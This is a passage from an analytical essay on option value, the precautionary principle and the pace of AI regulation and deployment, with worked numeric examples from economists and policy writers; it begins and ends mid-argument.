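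They oppose heavy rules now partly because regulation is hard to change once in place. Their example of a rule that would have become outdated is SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency could have updated the definition quickly, but changing the figure in the bill would have required another law.

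The same reasoning leads Winter and Bullock to oppose a broad federal ban on state AI laws. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban of this kind from a budget bill. They argue that Congress, which passed only 27 laws in 2023, would have been unlikely to reverse the ban or to replace it with federal rules soon. The ban appeared to postpone regulation, but it could have removed the option to regulate.

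In the AI law example, suppose the government has only a 30 per cent chance of being able to act later. Waiting is then worth 1.8, slightly less than the 2 from passing the law now. If the government spends 1 on building capacity and this raises the chance to 80 per cent, building capacity and waiting is worth 0.8 × 6 − 1 = 3.8, more than either alternative. The government accepts a small sunk cost now to avoid a larger one for a law that might prove unnecessary.

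Winter and Bullock go further and argue that governments should spend almost without limit on such measures, because the stakes are so high that even a 5 per cent chance of some benefit would justify the cost. But the right budget depends on how much a measure improves the outcome. In the example, the government should pay at most 2.8 for the extra capacity, because the best plan is worth 2 without it and waiting is worth 4.8 with it.

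Their main proposals would also collect information without giving agencies much new power to act on it. They say this keeps the risk of abuse low, and they leave out wider emergency powers because they fear a government could turn them against its opponents. An agency that discovers a serious danger may therefore still need a new law from Congress, which rarely passes one. Another of their suggestions would help with this: passing rules now that take effect only if a defined danger appears.

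Two readers of a shorter version by Bullock (2026) raised further difficulties. One noted that the Supreme Court had ruled in June that the president can remove members of the Federal Trade Commission, which handles many technology cases, at will. That could make it harder to build an expert staff whose work outlasts one administration. The other thought the harder problem was deciding when to use the option.

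The capacity may also be ready too late. If it takes three years to build, and transformative AI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten years, it will be late in 30 per cent of cases. Nikola Jurkovic's *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (2026) puts the median date for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, at perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows development. On that forecast, a three-year programme would finish too late more than half the time.

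### Regulation with a way out

*Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Gibson and Tang, 2025), a Harvard Kennedy School paper, treats AI regulation as an investment with options to delay, expand, revise or abandon it. It also recommends erring on the side of caution, because the harm could be close to existential. Rinehart also reasons from real options but emphasises the option to regulate later, while Gibson and Tang also count the option to undo a rule.

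This can change the decision. Suppose half the cost of the AI law can be recovered by repealing it if the risk proves minor. Passing it now is then worth 0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 5 = 5 instead of 2. Waiting is still worth 6 if the government is certain to be able to act later, but if the chance of that is below 83 per cent, passing the law now is better.

The higher value depends on the government actually repealing the law, so Gibson and Tang call for continued monitoring and a willingness to reopen decisions. Lawmakers could help by setting an expiry date, so that a rule ends unless they renew it. This makes an unnecessary rule easier to remove, but a necessary one may lapse because the legislature cannot agree. Even after repeal, companies may be unable to recover the money they spent on compliance.

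Gibson and Tang also suggest break-even analysis when nobody can estimate the benefits well. The analyst works out how likely or how large a harm would have to be for a rule to be worthwhile, as in the lake table. In the version of the AI law without repeal, passing the law is better than never passing it if the chance of serious harm is above one in three. To compare passing it now with waiting, the analyst must also estimate how much the government will learn and whether it will be able to respond.

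### Would a pause be hard to end?

The pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that a pause in AI development would probably be hard to reverse, although it looks like the most reversible form of caution because companies could simply start again. On this account, AI progress depends on better chips, which come steadily over the long run, and on rapidly growing investment, which depends on market sentiment. If a pause broke that momentum, investors would be hard to win back, so a pause would probably lead to an "AI winter", a long period of low funding. The writer considers never developing superintelligence worse than even a moderate existential risk.

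Katja Grace (2026) had taken the opposite view earlier that month in *Live disagreements with people around me*. She thinks there is little risk that people would fail to restart for an extremely long time, because they are unlikely to forget about such a valuable technology.

The importance of this disagreement depends on what the pause would achieve. Suppose safely developed superintelligence is worth 100 and a catastrophe is worth nothing. Developing it now carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, so it is worth 80 on average. A pause would allow research that halves the risk, but might never end. Leaving aside what people lose during the delay itself, the break-even chance of a permanent pause is:

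- 11 per cent if a world without superintelligence is worth nothing;
- 25 per cent if such a world is worth 50;
- 50 per cent if it is worth 70.

If a world without superintelligence is worth 80 or more, the pause is worthwhile even if it is certain never to end. The results also depend on how much people learn during the pause. If research reduced the risk only from 20 to 18 per cent, and a world without superintelligence were worth 50, a 6 per cent chance of a permanent pause would cancel the benefit.

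The argument about investment supports a long delay better than a permanent stop. Suppose a pause cut spending on computing to a tenth of its former level, while chips went on doubling in performance per dollar every two years. After about seven years, the smaller budget would buy as much computing as the original one had. Chip progress might slow without demand from AI companies, so the delay could be longer. But existing research and many of the data centres would remain available, although their chips would age.

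Politics is more likely to make a pause permanent. Many countries banned human reproductive cloning decades ago and have kept the ban. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) describes plans for a global AI pause that would ideally last decades. In some versions, supporters would "fortify" the pause so that it could last indefinitely.

Joe Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, gives a practical reason why restarting AI development after an agreed stop could be difficult. Countries can stop by agreeing on what to forbid, but to approve further development they also need a shared way to judge which systems are safe. That may require them to reveal algorithms and other secrets. If a treaty covers only the stop, restarting would depend on a later negotiation that could fail.

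Carlsmith also sees the opposite danger, that a pause would not last long enough. Governments can monitor large supplies of chips more easily than research on algorithms. As algorithms improve, chips outside the agreement can produce more capable systems, and a rival may catch up or overtake. He still favours "building the brakes", or creating the ability to slow down if stronger evidence shows it is necessary. Like radical optionality, this depends on having enough time. Jurkovic argues that if the leading company fails to make its systems safe while AI is accelerating AI research, in many cases only a pause or a sharp slowdown within the next 6 to 12 months would avoid catastrophe.

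How reversible a pause is therefore depends partly on its design. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that a single leading company stop training more capable models and move its staff to safety research and products instead of dismissing them. It would resume training if its pause did not lead others to stop. This would keep the company's team together and might let it continue earning money, so its irreversible losses would be smaller than in the pause that wolajacy describes. The company would still lose some of its lead, and it would have to judge whether its rivals had really stopped. Irving argues that companies rarely act on such ambiguous evidence.

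Under a speed limit, less would have to stop and restart. Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed a legal limit on how fast AI systems may be used to build their successors, and that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version internally. Investment and research could continue, so the danger of a funding collapse would be smaller. But people would have less time to learn before each new system arrived, and whether that time is enough depends on how quickly tests can reveal a serious fault.

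## From option value to a precautionary principle, and the charge of excess

The precautionary principle is a family of rules under which serious possible harm justifies protective action before the evidence is conclusive. It emerged in West German environmental policy in the 1970s, and versions of it now appear in treaties, national laws and city ordinances. Supporters often defend it by pointing to irreversible harm, and critics answer that it would stop almost any new technology. Quasi-option value (QOV) supports only the milder versions.

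### Weak and strong forms

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the UN's *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, adopted in 1992. Under it, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, calls this the weak form and contrasts it with two stricter ones.

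| Form | Example | What triggers protection | Role of costs | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rio Declaration, 1992 | A threat of serious or irreversible damage | Measures must be cost-effective | Not stated |
| Strong | Wingspread Statement by 32 scientists, lawyers, philosophers and activists, 1998 | A threat of any harm to health or the environment | Not mentioned | On whoever proposes the activity |
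| Super-strong | Testimony to the US Senate by the president of Friends of the Earth, 2002 | A risk of significant damage whose nature or likelihood is uncertain | Not mentioned | On the proposer, who must show that the damage will not occur |

The weak form of the precautionary principle rules out one excuse for delay but keeps the comparison of costs and benefits. The super-strong form, read literally, requires certainty. Kaivanto notes that this is a higher standard than even proof beyond reasonable doubt in an American court, which requires a probability somewhere above 99 per cent.

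Option value supports a weak form of precaution, in which avoiding an irreversible choice earns a finite premium. In the valley example, where QOV is 3, the government should give up an immediate gain of 2 to keep the land wild, but it should take a gain of 4 even though nobody has shown that the valley is worthless. If no information is coming, the premium disappears. Protection may still be right, but the argument for it must then rest on the expected harm.

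A demand for proof can destroy option value. If the survey that is right 90 per cent of the time reports that the valley is not valuable, there is still about a 3 per cent chance that it is, so a government that insists on certainty will never develop it. Preserving the valley is then worth only 4, compared with 7.3 for a government that acts on the survey. A ban that no realistic evidence could lift removes the later choice just as development does.

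Few researchers have measured the premium. The OECD chapter on quasi-option value describes a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, who found that uncertainty justified more conservation. But quasi-option value mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how much the forests benefit the rest of the world. The premium can also count against protection. At Clear Lake in Iowa, researchers asked people what they would pay for cleaner water if they could instead wait a year and learn more about its benefits. The compensation people wanted for committing at once was more than 75 per cent of their average willingness to pay, although the sample was only 158 people.

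### Sunstein's two principles

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is a leading critic of strong precaution, but he has proposed two narrower principles. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) calls the first the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. It says that regulators who know little about the size and likelihood of an irreversible harm should buy an "option" to prevent it later. For example, cutting greenhouse gas emissions early costs money now but keeps open the chance to avoid the worst damage if warming turns out to be severe. Winter and Bullock's plan to build up the government's capacity to regulate AI is an option of the same kind.

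American law protects later choices partly through timing. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein 2008) explains that federal agencies must discuss any "irreversible and irretrievable" use of resources in a proposed project. Courts have insisted that agencies prepare their environmental statements before making such commitments, while the findings can still affect the decision.

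In the same essay, Sunstein separates this economic idea from an ethical one. When people call the extinction of a species irreversible, they may mean that the species is different in kind from everything else, so neither money nor another species can replace it. They don't have to think it is infinitely valuable. This claim doesn't depend on learning, because people could know exactly what they were about to lose and still object. Sunstein accepts that it leads to no particular policy or premium, only to a way of thinking about the loss.

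His second principle, the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, calls for special precautions against worst-case scenarios. Like the case for Zeckhauser's fire engine, it rests on the size of a loss rather than on learning. The difficulty is deciding how much to spend when nobody knows how likely the worst case is.

### When the worst cases dominate the calculation

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that uncertainty about extreme outcomes can overwhelm the rest of a cost-benefit analysis. He asked how much people should give up today to be sure of one extra unit of consumption in the future. The answer depends on how poor they might be by then, because an extra unit is worth most to people who have almost nothing.

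Suppose future consumption is e^Y times today's, where Y is the growth that people cannot predict. If their relative risk aversion is η (eta), an extra unit is then worth e^(−ηY) to them, relative to its value today. The analyst needs the average of this quantity over all possible values of Y:

1. If Y follows a normal distribution with a known mean μ and a known standard deviation s, the average is finite. It equals exp(−ημ + ½η²s²), before any discount for time.
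2. In practice nobody knows s, and researchers have to estimate it from a limited number of observations. Allowing for all the values that s might have turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution, which has fat tails: the chance of an extreme outcome shrinks only as a power of its size.
3. For very bad outcomes, e^(−ηY) grows exponentially, which is faster than those probabilities shrink. The average is therefore infinite.

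Further observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number of them makes the average finite. Weitzman is therefore concerned with extremes so rare that experience cannot show how likely they are, whereas QOV depends on what people will learn in time.

Weitzman does not accept an infinite answer. He sets a floor under consumption, below which society would die, and ties it to a parameter λ (lambda), which measures how much consumption society would give up to reduce the risk of its own end. With η = 2, the floor is 1/(1 + λ) of today's consumption. If λ is 100, roughly the figure for one person's life when measured in years of consumption, the floor is about 1 per cent. If λ is 1,000, it is 0.1 per cent. The average grows without limit as λ does, a result he calls the dismal theorem. In practice, an analyst has to consider outcomes in which people lose 99 per cent of their consumption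 or more, and the result depends heavily on λ, which nobody knows.

Weitzman estimated a roughly 5 per cent chance that the planet would warm by more than 10°C within about two centuries if governments tightened climate policies only gradually. He based this partly on 22 studies which, on average, gave a 5 per cent chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by more than 7°C. Scientists have since narrowed the range, and in 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged that a doubling would very likely cause between 2 and 5°C of eventual warming.

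A simpler calculation shows when rare disasters dominate the expected loss. Suppose a loss of 1 has a 10 per cent chance, a loss of 10 has a 1 per cent chance, a loss of 100 has a 0.1 per cent chance, and so on. Each possible loss adds 0.1 to the expected loss, so the total grows without limit. If the chance instead falls twentyfold at each step, the losses add 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on, and the total approaches 0.2. The rare disasters still double the expected loss, but an analyst can ignore those beyond a certain size with little error.

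Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, accepts that the first kind of case is possible but argues that it needs special conditions beyond fat tails. Suppose the probability density of very low consumption c is proportional to c^k, so that a lower k means a fatter tail. With relative risk aversion α, expected utility is finite if k + 2 > α. It is finite with α = 2.5 and k = 1.5, but infinite with α = 3.5 and k = 1.

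The theorem also requires the loss to become infinitely bad as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus objects that a society with such preferences would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid, however small its chance of hitting the Earth. Real societies tolerate some tiny risks when preventing them would be ruinously expensive.

His most useful point for policy is that the theorem does not model the effect of any policy. If nothing could stop the very worst asteroids, the expected loss from asteroids might be infinite, but it would be the same whatever people did and so should not affect their choice. An analyst has to estimate how much an action reduces the tail, which cannot be inferred from the expected loss from the tail alone.

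Nordhaus also checked the theorem against records of past collapses in consumption and found that the tail was not fat enough for it to apply. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a collapse that destroyed a whole society would have left no economic statistics. Nordhaus still concludes that analysts must take great care to include extreme events. Once Weitzman has set his floor, both views can give a finite answer, and the two mainly disagree about how fat the tail is and how large a loss to allow for.

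### The argument from ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, go further and reject cost-benefit analysis for one class of risks. They apply their principle only to "ruin", meaning total and irreversible failure that could spread through a whole system, such as human extinction, and recommend ordinary risk management for localised harm. They would therefore severely restrict genetically modified crops, which they think could cause global harm, but not nuclear energy, whose possible damage they consider more limited and better understood.

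Their first argument is that small risks of ruin accumulate. A society that accepts a one-in-10,000 chance of ruin once has the same reason to accept it again. After about 7,000 such risks, the cumulative chance of ruin is 50 per cent, and after 46,000 it is 99 per cent.

The arithmetic is right if the risk stays the same each time. If the first step carries a one-in-10,000 risk and each later step is half as risky as the one before, the total never exceeds two in 10,000, however many steps people take. Refusing one risk can also leave people exposed to others. Suppose natural hazards have a one-in-10,000 chance of destroying civilisation each year, and a new technology would halve that chance but carries a single one-in-1,000 risk of ruin. After 20 years the technology has removed as much risk as it added, and from then on a society that refused it has faced more total risk.

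Taleb and colleagues would probably question the natural hazard, because they put the risk from ordinary natural variation at practically zero, on the evidence that the Earth has survived about three billion years of it. But life's long survival is weak evidence that any one species is safe, because most species that ever lived are extinct.

Their second argument is that ruin lasts for ever, so its total harm is infinite, and any chance of an infinite harm outweighs every finite gain. Nordhaus's asteroid, which he described four years earlier, is already an answer to this step. There are other problems with it:

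- benefits can last for ever too, as when people eradicate a disease, and the comparison is then between two infinite amounts;
- a 1 per cent chance and a one-in-a-billion chance of infinite harm have the same infinite expected cost, so the calculation cannot show which is worse;
- if civilisation has even a one-in-1,000 chance of ending each year for other reasons, its expected future is about 1,000 years, and the loss is finite.

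The strongest part of the argument is about evidence. People usually learn from disasters, but nobody can learn from one that leaves no survivors, and a clean record so far proves little about such a risk. Much therefore depends on which risks belong in this class. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences found no substantiated evidence that the genetically modified crops on sale were more dangerous to health than conventional ones. Taleb and colleagues would not count this as proof of safety, since they hold that evidence of ruin always comes too late. The dispute is therefore about whether harm from a modified crop could plausibly spread around the world, which biologists can investigate before any disaster.

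### Risks on every side

The science policy scholar Andy Stirling (2016) complains that critics of precaution often ignore the form it takes in a particular case. The complaint is fair, because several of the standard objections defeat the strong forms but hardly affect the weak form.

One objection is that everything is irreversible, since time runs only one way. Sunstein's examples are an afternoon spent playing tennis instead of working, and an Alaskan oil project that starts five years late. The afternoon and the five years of oil supplies are lost for good, but the oil is still in the ground and the owner can still drill. The lost time is a cost of delay, which the option-value calculation already subtracts. QOV arises only from a step that removes the later choice.

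A more serious objection is that precaution creates risks of its own. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that the strong form of the principle "leads in no directions at all". Regulation, inaction and everything in between may each cause serious harm, so a rule against risking such harm forbids them all. He suggests that people overlook this because they neglect the wider effects of regulation, which he calls "system neglect".

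For example, governments agreed to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) because these gases were destroying the ozone layer. Kaivanto, drawing on work by John Graham and Jonathan Wiener, notes that the substitutes did little or no damage to ozone, but some proved toxic to laboratory animals and some cost many times as much, which slowed the spread of refrigeration in poor countries. The substitutes also warmed the climate, whereas the warming and cooling effects of CFCs had roughly cancelled out. Under the strong form, a government could have objected both to CFCs and to replacing them.

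The usual reply is that the risks are not always equal. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing* compares offshore oil drilling with saving energy and argues that only drilling risks catastrophic and irreversible harm. Where one risk is clearly worse, as in that example, precaution does favour one choice. But a government has to compare the risks to find that out, and that comparison is part of the weak form of the principle. The OECD's *The PP and innovation* adds that the danger of paralysis is greatest when officials use the principle for high-level yes-or-no decisions.

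The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that societies become safer largely by trying things, making mistakes and correcting them, so a rule that demands proof of safety before any trial also prevents people from discovering safer methods. The Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) applies this reasoning to AI and objects to a default that puts the burden of proof on innovators. Trial and error works if people survive the errors and notice them in time. This holds for most products but is least likely to hold for the ruinous harms that worry Taleb and colleagues.

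### Inconsistency

The philosopher Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that strict precautionary rules conflict with widely accepted conditions for rational choice. One is continuity, which means that some benefit can make up for a small enough increase in the chance of disaster. A rule of always choosing the option with the lowest chance of disaster violates continuity. It would rule out a cure for malaria that raised the chance of catastrophe by one in a trillion. Kaivanto makes the same criticism of the strong and super-strong forms, because both forbid trading safety for anything else.

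Defenders can give up continuity without contradicting themselves. They can rank options first by the chance of ruin and use other benefits only to break ties. But exact ties hardly ever occur, so these benefits would almost never matter.

An obvious repair, ignoring differences in risk below, say, one in a million, leads to a contradiction. Suppose options A, B and C carry chances of ruin of 0, 0.6 and 1.2 in a million, and their benefits are 1, 2 and 3. The rule ranks B above A and C above B, because in each pair the difference in risk is small enough to ignore and the riskier option brings more benefit. But it also ranks A above C, because C's extra risk is above the limit, so whichever option a government picks, the rule ranks another one higher.

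A fixed ceiling on the total risk avoids this circle. With a ceiling of one in a million, the government rules out C and chooses B. The ceiling still permits a risk of 0.99 in a million and forbids one of 1.01 in a million, which is hard to justify in principle, although engineers and regulators often accept such cut-offs because they are practical.

### Counting the same loss twice

Adding a premium for irreversibility to a loss already valued as permanent is a mistake if that value includes the benefit of deciding later with more information. In the valley example, an official who uses today's averages values preserving at 5, and adding the quasi-option value of 3 gives the correct 8. An official who has accounted for the later decision already has 8, and adding the quasi-option value again gives 11. If developing now is worth 9, the first official correctly develops the valley and the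 second wrongly preserves it.

The same error appears in lists of environmental benefits. The OECD chapter warns that authors often treat QOV as a component of a site's total economic value, alongside recreation and the value people place on its existence.

American rules make the confusion more likely. Sunstein reports that agencies assessing damage to natural resources must consider option value, in the older sense of what people would pay to keep open the possibility of a visit. He says this is closely related to the regulator's option to respond to new information, though he notes that some economists doubt whether the older kind is a separate value at all. An agency that adds existence value, the older option value and an irreversibility premium may count the same wish to preserve a place several times.

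The best defence of the premium is that it pays for a later choice and not for permanence, which the first figure already covers.

### Tiny probabilities and unseen benefits

If a loss is vast enough, even a minute probability of it can dominate a decision. Giving survival a finite value partly solves this problem. Suppose the world's yearly income is about $100 trillion and people value avoiding extinction at 1,000 years of that income. Spending $10 trillion on prevention is then worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than one in 10,000. If they value it at a million years of income, the threshold is one in 10 million. A finite value keeps the expected loss finite, but very small probabilities can still determine the decision, and estimates of them are often little better than guesses.

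Many regulators therefore ignore risks below a fixed level, which lawyers call *de minimis*. Taleb and colleagues would recognise the weakness in this rule, which is that small risks add up. If 10,000 separate activities each carry a risk just under one in a million, their combined risk is almost 1 per cent. Kaivanto argues that the level should instead vary with the consequences of a mistake and the quality of the evidence. An official can then ignore a one-in-a-million risk of a ruined crop and still investigate a one-in-a-million risk of a global pandemic.

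Critics also say that precaution hides the benefits people lose by doing without a new technology. People can see the victims of a harmful product, but they can rarely identify those whom a delayed product would have helped. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics* reports Sunstein's explanation that people hate losses more than they enjoy gains and so give too little weight to benefits they never receive. ITIF (2019), a technology policy think tank in Washington, warned that policies focused on hypothetical worst cases would slow the adoption of AI. Nick Bostrom has argued that delaying advanced AI could itself lead to deaths.

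The charge of excess is fair against any rule that leaves out costs. The option-value calculation includes them and distinguishes a delay from a ban. At an interest rate of 4 per cent, a two-year delay that leaves a project's benefits otherwise unchanged removes about 7.5 per cent of its present value, whereas a permanent ban removes all of it. But if people die during the delay because they lack the technology, that loss is also permanent, and it belongs in the calculation for the same reason as any other death.

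### Precaution as a choice between two errors

Supporters of new technology have a counterpart to the precautionary principle. Since 2013, a group of European companies has promoted an "innovation principle", under which EU institutions should fully assess how a proposed rule would affect innovation. Under ITIF's much stronger version, speculative concerns should not hold back the concrete benefits of AI. Kaivanto calls this version a mirror image of super-strong precaution.

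He argues that the weak forms of the two principles are compatible, because both require regulators to count the costs of two mistakes. A regulator may block a harmless technology or permit a harmful one. The choice depends on this ratio:

R = (chance it is harmless × cost of wrongly blocking it) ÷ (chance it is harmful × cost of wrongly permitting it)

Each cost is the extra loss from making the wrong decision instead of the right one. If tests reveal nothing, the regulator should block the technology when R is below 1 and permit it when R is above 1. Comparing needless protection with harmful delay gives the same rule.

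When tests are informative, the regulator should wait, monitor and decide from the results in a middle range of cases. Kaivanto calls the three responses red, amber and green lights. The width of the amber range depends on d′, the gap between the average test scores of harmful and harmless technologies, measured in standard deviations. The limits below come from his formulas, counting a decision as settled in advance if a test has no more than about a 0.4 per cent chance of changing it.

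| Quality of the tests, d′ | Chance that a harmful technology scores worse than a harmless one | Red light if R is below | Green light if R is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 56% | 0.57 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 76% | 0.043 | 23 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.0007 | about 1,490 |

Suppose a technology has a 10 per cent chance of being harmful, and permitting it wrongly would cost 20 times as much as blocking it wrongly. R is then 0.45. With the poor tests in the second row, the regulator should block it at once. With the better tests in the third row, it should run them and follow the results. Better tests therefore reduce the need for both outright bans and unconditional approval. Distrust of tests may explain some of the hostility in debates about AI. People who don't trust any test have no amber range (top row), so a small disagreement about costs can put them on opposite sides.

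In this model, precaution corrects for the convention, common to many scientific fields, of accepting a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm whatever the consequences. Policy based only on whether a finding passes that test leaves out how serious each kind of error would be. Kaivanto thinks that if scientists and officials reported and used full probabilities instead, nobody would need a precautionary principle.

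He includes QOV in the cost of wrongly permitting a harmful technology, since permission ends the chance to decide later with better evidence. This account is incomplete, because if people can learn about a technology only by using it, blocking it also loses information, which should raise the cost of wrongly blocking it.

Kaivanto uses the model to explain regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tests a product for a limited time and at limited scale while a regulator watches. These limits reduce the harm from wrongly permitting the product and keep the decision in the amber range. Britain's medicines regulator opened a sandbox in 2024 for AI medical devices, whose intended uses it can list.

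Kaivanto concludes that his model cannot justify a sandbox for general-purpose AI models, because their possible uses and misuses are open-ended and so nobody can list the losses from each error. He also expects opposing groups to contest whatever numbers a regulator chooses. The reconciliation therefore works better for specific products than for the general-purpose models at the centre of the argument over AI.

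### What a defensible premium has to specify

Suppose a company wants to sell a pesticide that would bring benefits of $10 million a year. Researchers are studying whether it would wipe out a local bee species, and the study needs two years. There is a 10 per cent chance that it would, in which case a ban would save $300 million net of the lost benefits. The study has an 80 per cent chance of finishing on time, and if it is late the regulator will approve the pesticide anyway.

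If the results are reliable and even a short period of use would kill off the bees, waiting for the study is worth 0.8 × 0.1 × $300 million, or $24 million. The delay costs $20 million, so the regulator should wait. If the study's chance of finishing on time were below two in three, the regulator should approve the pesticide now.

This calculation needs four things, which anyone who asks for a premium on irreversible harm should be able to supply. The first is the information, here a study that can tell whether the pesticide kills the bees. A general hope that science will advance is too vague to quantify. The second is a date, because a result that arrives after the decision has no option value. If the study runs late, the regulator has to justify any further delay with a new date and a new estimate of what the study will find.

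The third is the later choice that the information would change. The regulator should say beforehand which results would lead to a ban and which to approval, and it must have the legal power to act on either. A regulator who cannot name any result that would lead to approval is proposing a ban, and must justify it by the size of the expected harm. The last is the loss from delay, including forgone benefits and any harm from the older pesticides that people keep using.

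## How fast to deploy AI while its harms are being learned

Governments deciding how fast companies may deploy AI have no equivalent of the study in the pesticide example, where the regulator knew what would be tested and when the study was due to finish. Some AI harms may emerge with time, others may emerge only once many people use a system, and researchers may be able to prevent some given enough time. The results of recent models of this decision range from decades of gradual adoption to an almost immediate launch, mainly because of different assumptions about what happens during a delay.

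### When time alone reveals the harm

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one such as generative AI. The new technology improves faster, but it may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. If a disaster happens, sectors that can still return to the old technology do so, but each sector that has switched has a chance η (eta) of being unable to go back.

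At first nobody knows whether a disaster is coming. Let μ (mu) be the estimated chance that one is, and λ (lambda) the yearly rate at which it arrives if so. Each year without a disaster lowers μ. If λ is 0.05, the odds of a disaster halve about every 14 years, so μ falls from 20 per cent to 8 per cent after about 21 years.

A sector should use the new technology when this year's gain is larger than the expected loss:

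αQN − QO > μλη × [QO/(ρ − gO) + (δ − α)QN/(ρ − gN)]

QO and QN are the productivities of the old and new technologies, gO and gN are their growth rates, and ρ (rho) is the discount rate. α measures how well the new technology suits the sector, and δ is the yearly damage it does after a disaster, per unit of QN. The terms before the bracket on the right give the chance that a disaster happens this year and the sector cannot return to the old technology. The bracket is the present value of what the sector then loses, which is the output of the old technology plus the amount by which the damage exceeds the output of the new one.

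If sectors differ only in δ, there is a break-even level of damage, L:

(L − α)/(ρ − gN) = (α − e^(−q))/(μλη) − e^(−q)/(ρ − gO)

Here q is the logarithm of QN/QO. Sectors with damage below L should adopt the new technology, and the others should wait.

Suppose α is 1 and q is 0.2, so the new technology is about 22 per cent more productive than the old one. Let ρ be 0.04, gN 0.03, gO 0.02, λ 0.05 and η 0.5. If the estimated chance of a disaster is 50 per cent, L is 0.74. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage is at least as large as the new technology's output, so δ is at least 1, which is above L, and no sector should adopt. If the estimated chance is 8 per cent, L is about 1.5. With damages spread evenly between 1 and 5, as in their example, about 12 per cent of sectors should adopt.

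Faster growth can make this threshold stricter. If gN rises from 0.03 to 0.035 and nothing else changes, L falls from 1.5 to 1.25, and only 6 per cent of sectors should adopt. In a sector that cannot go back, the damage grows along with the technology. The present value of that damage is 100 times its first-year amount at the lower growth rate and 200 times at the higher rate. The gain from adopting a year earlier is still only one year's extra output, so faster growth doubles the loss from a mistake but not the loss from waiting.

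Faster growth also widens the productivity gap, which favours adoption, but Acemoglu and Lensman show that this effect can dominate only in the early years. In their simulation, which starts with equal productivity and a 20 per cent chance of disaster, adoption begins slowly and then accelerates. All sectors switch within about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 per cent a year, but take almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8 per cent. The published version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), limits the claim about growth to cases where the damage is large. If a sector would still gain on balance after a disaster, faster growth can justify faster adoption.

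Companies left to themselves would adopt AI too early, because they bear only part of the damage. A tax can correct this if it differs by sector. Suppose the chance of disaster is 8 per cent, and a sector using AI would then do damage of 2, of which its companies would bear 1. With the other numbers as before, the right tax is 20 per cent of the sector's output. A single tax on all sectors delays adoption everywhere but cannot change which sectors adopt first. That matters if the most harmful uses are also profitable, as when a social media platform makes money from disinformation. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest letting low-damage sectors adopt freely and barring the others from adopting until a set date.

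The model's main weakness is its assumption that people learn about the technology's harms at the same speed however little they use it. When the estimated chance of disaster is 50 per cent, no sector adopts the technology, yet the estimate still falls. With the numbers above, adoption begins after about 14 years without a disaster. If harms appeared only in use, the estimate would stay at 50 per cent. The model also treats harmfulness as a single fact about the technology, though twenty years without a disaster from weak AI systems may be poor evidence about much stronger ones.

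### When harms appear only in use

Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, assumes the opposite, that regulators learn about AI's harms from its real-world use. He concludes that this generally favours faster adoption, because people find the harms sooner and can react to them. The case for speed is stronger if they can withdraw the technology afterwards.

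The value of deploying an AI system can depend heavily on whether people can withdraw it later. Suppose a system would bring benefits of 1 unit a year for ten years if it is harmless, and do net damage of 3 units a year over the same period if it is harmful. There is a 30 per cent chance that it is harmful, and only a year of use can show whether it is. Ignoring interest, full deployment is worth 6.1 units on average if people can always withdraw the system after the first year, and −2 if they never can. Full deployment is worthwhile on average as long as the chance of being unable to withdraw the system is below about 75 per cent.

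Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, recommend that a regulator first choose whether to release an AI system immediately or test it in a limited trial. If there is a trial, the regulator then uses the results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system. Taxes work less well in their model, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot see what each of them believes. As with the trial in the valley, a limited trial of AI helps only if its damage stays limited and its results apply to full deployment.

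### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

Regulators rarely know in advance whether they will learn about a technology's harms from its use or from the passage of time. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both. In its model, a company chooses how far to scale up a technology in each period and cannot scale it down again. The company learns from scaling up and from the passage of time, and what it learns from one may change how it interprets the other, for instance when a side effect of early use becomes visible only years later. The company knows at least as much as the regulator but is more eager to scale up, because it bears less of the harm or captures more of the gain.

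They propose an adaptive speed limit. In each period the regulator caps the technology at the scale it would choose itself, given what it knows, and it raises the cap as favourable evidence arrives. The company may go more slowly and pays no tax or penalty either way.

This rule gives the best worst-case result, whatever the company may know and however eager it is within the limits of the model. The argument has two parts:

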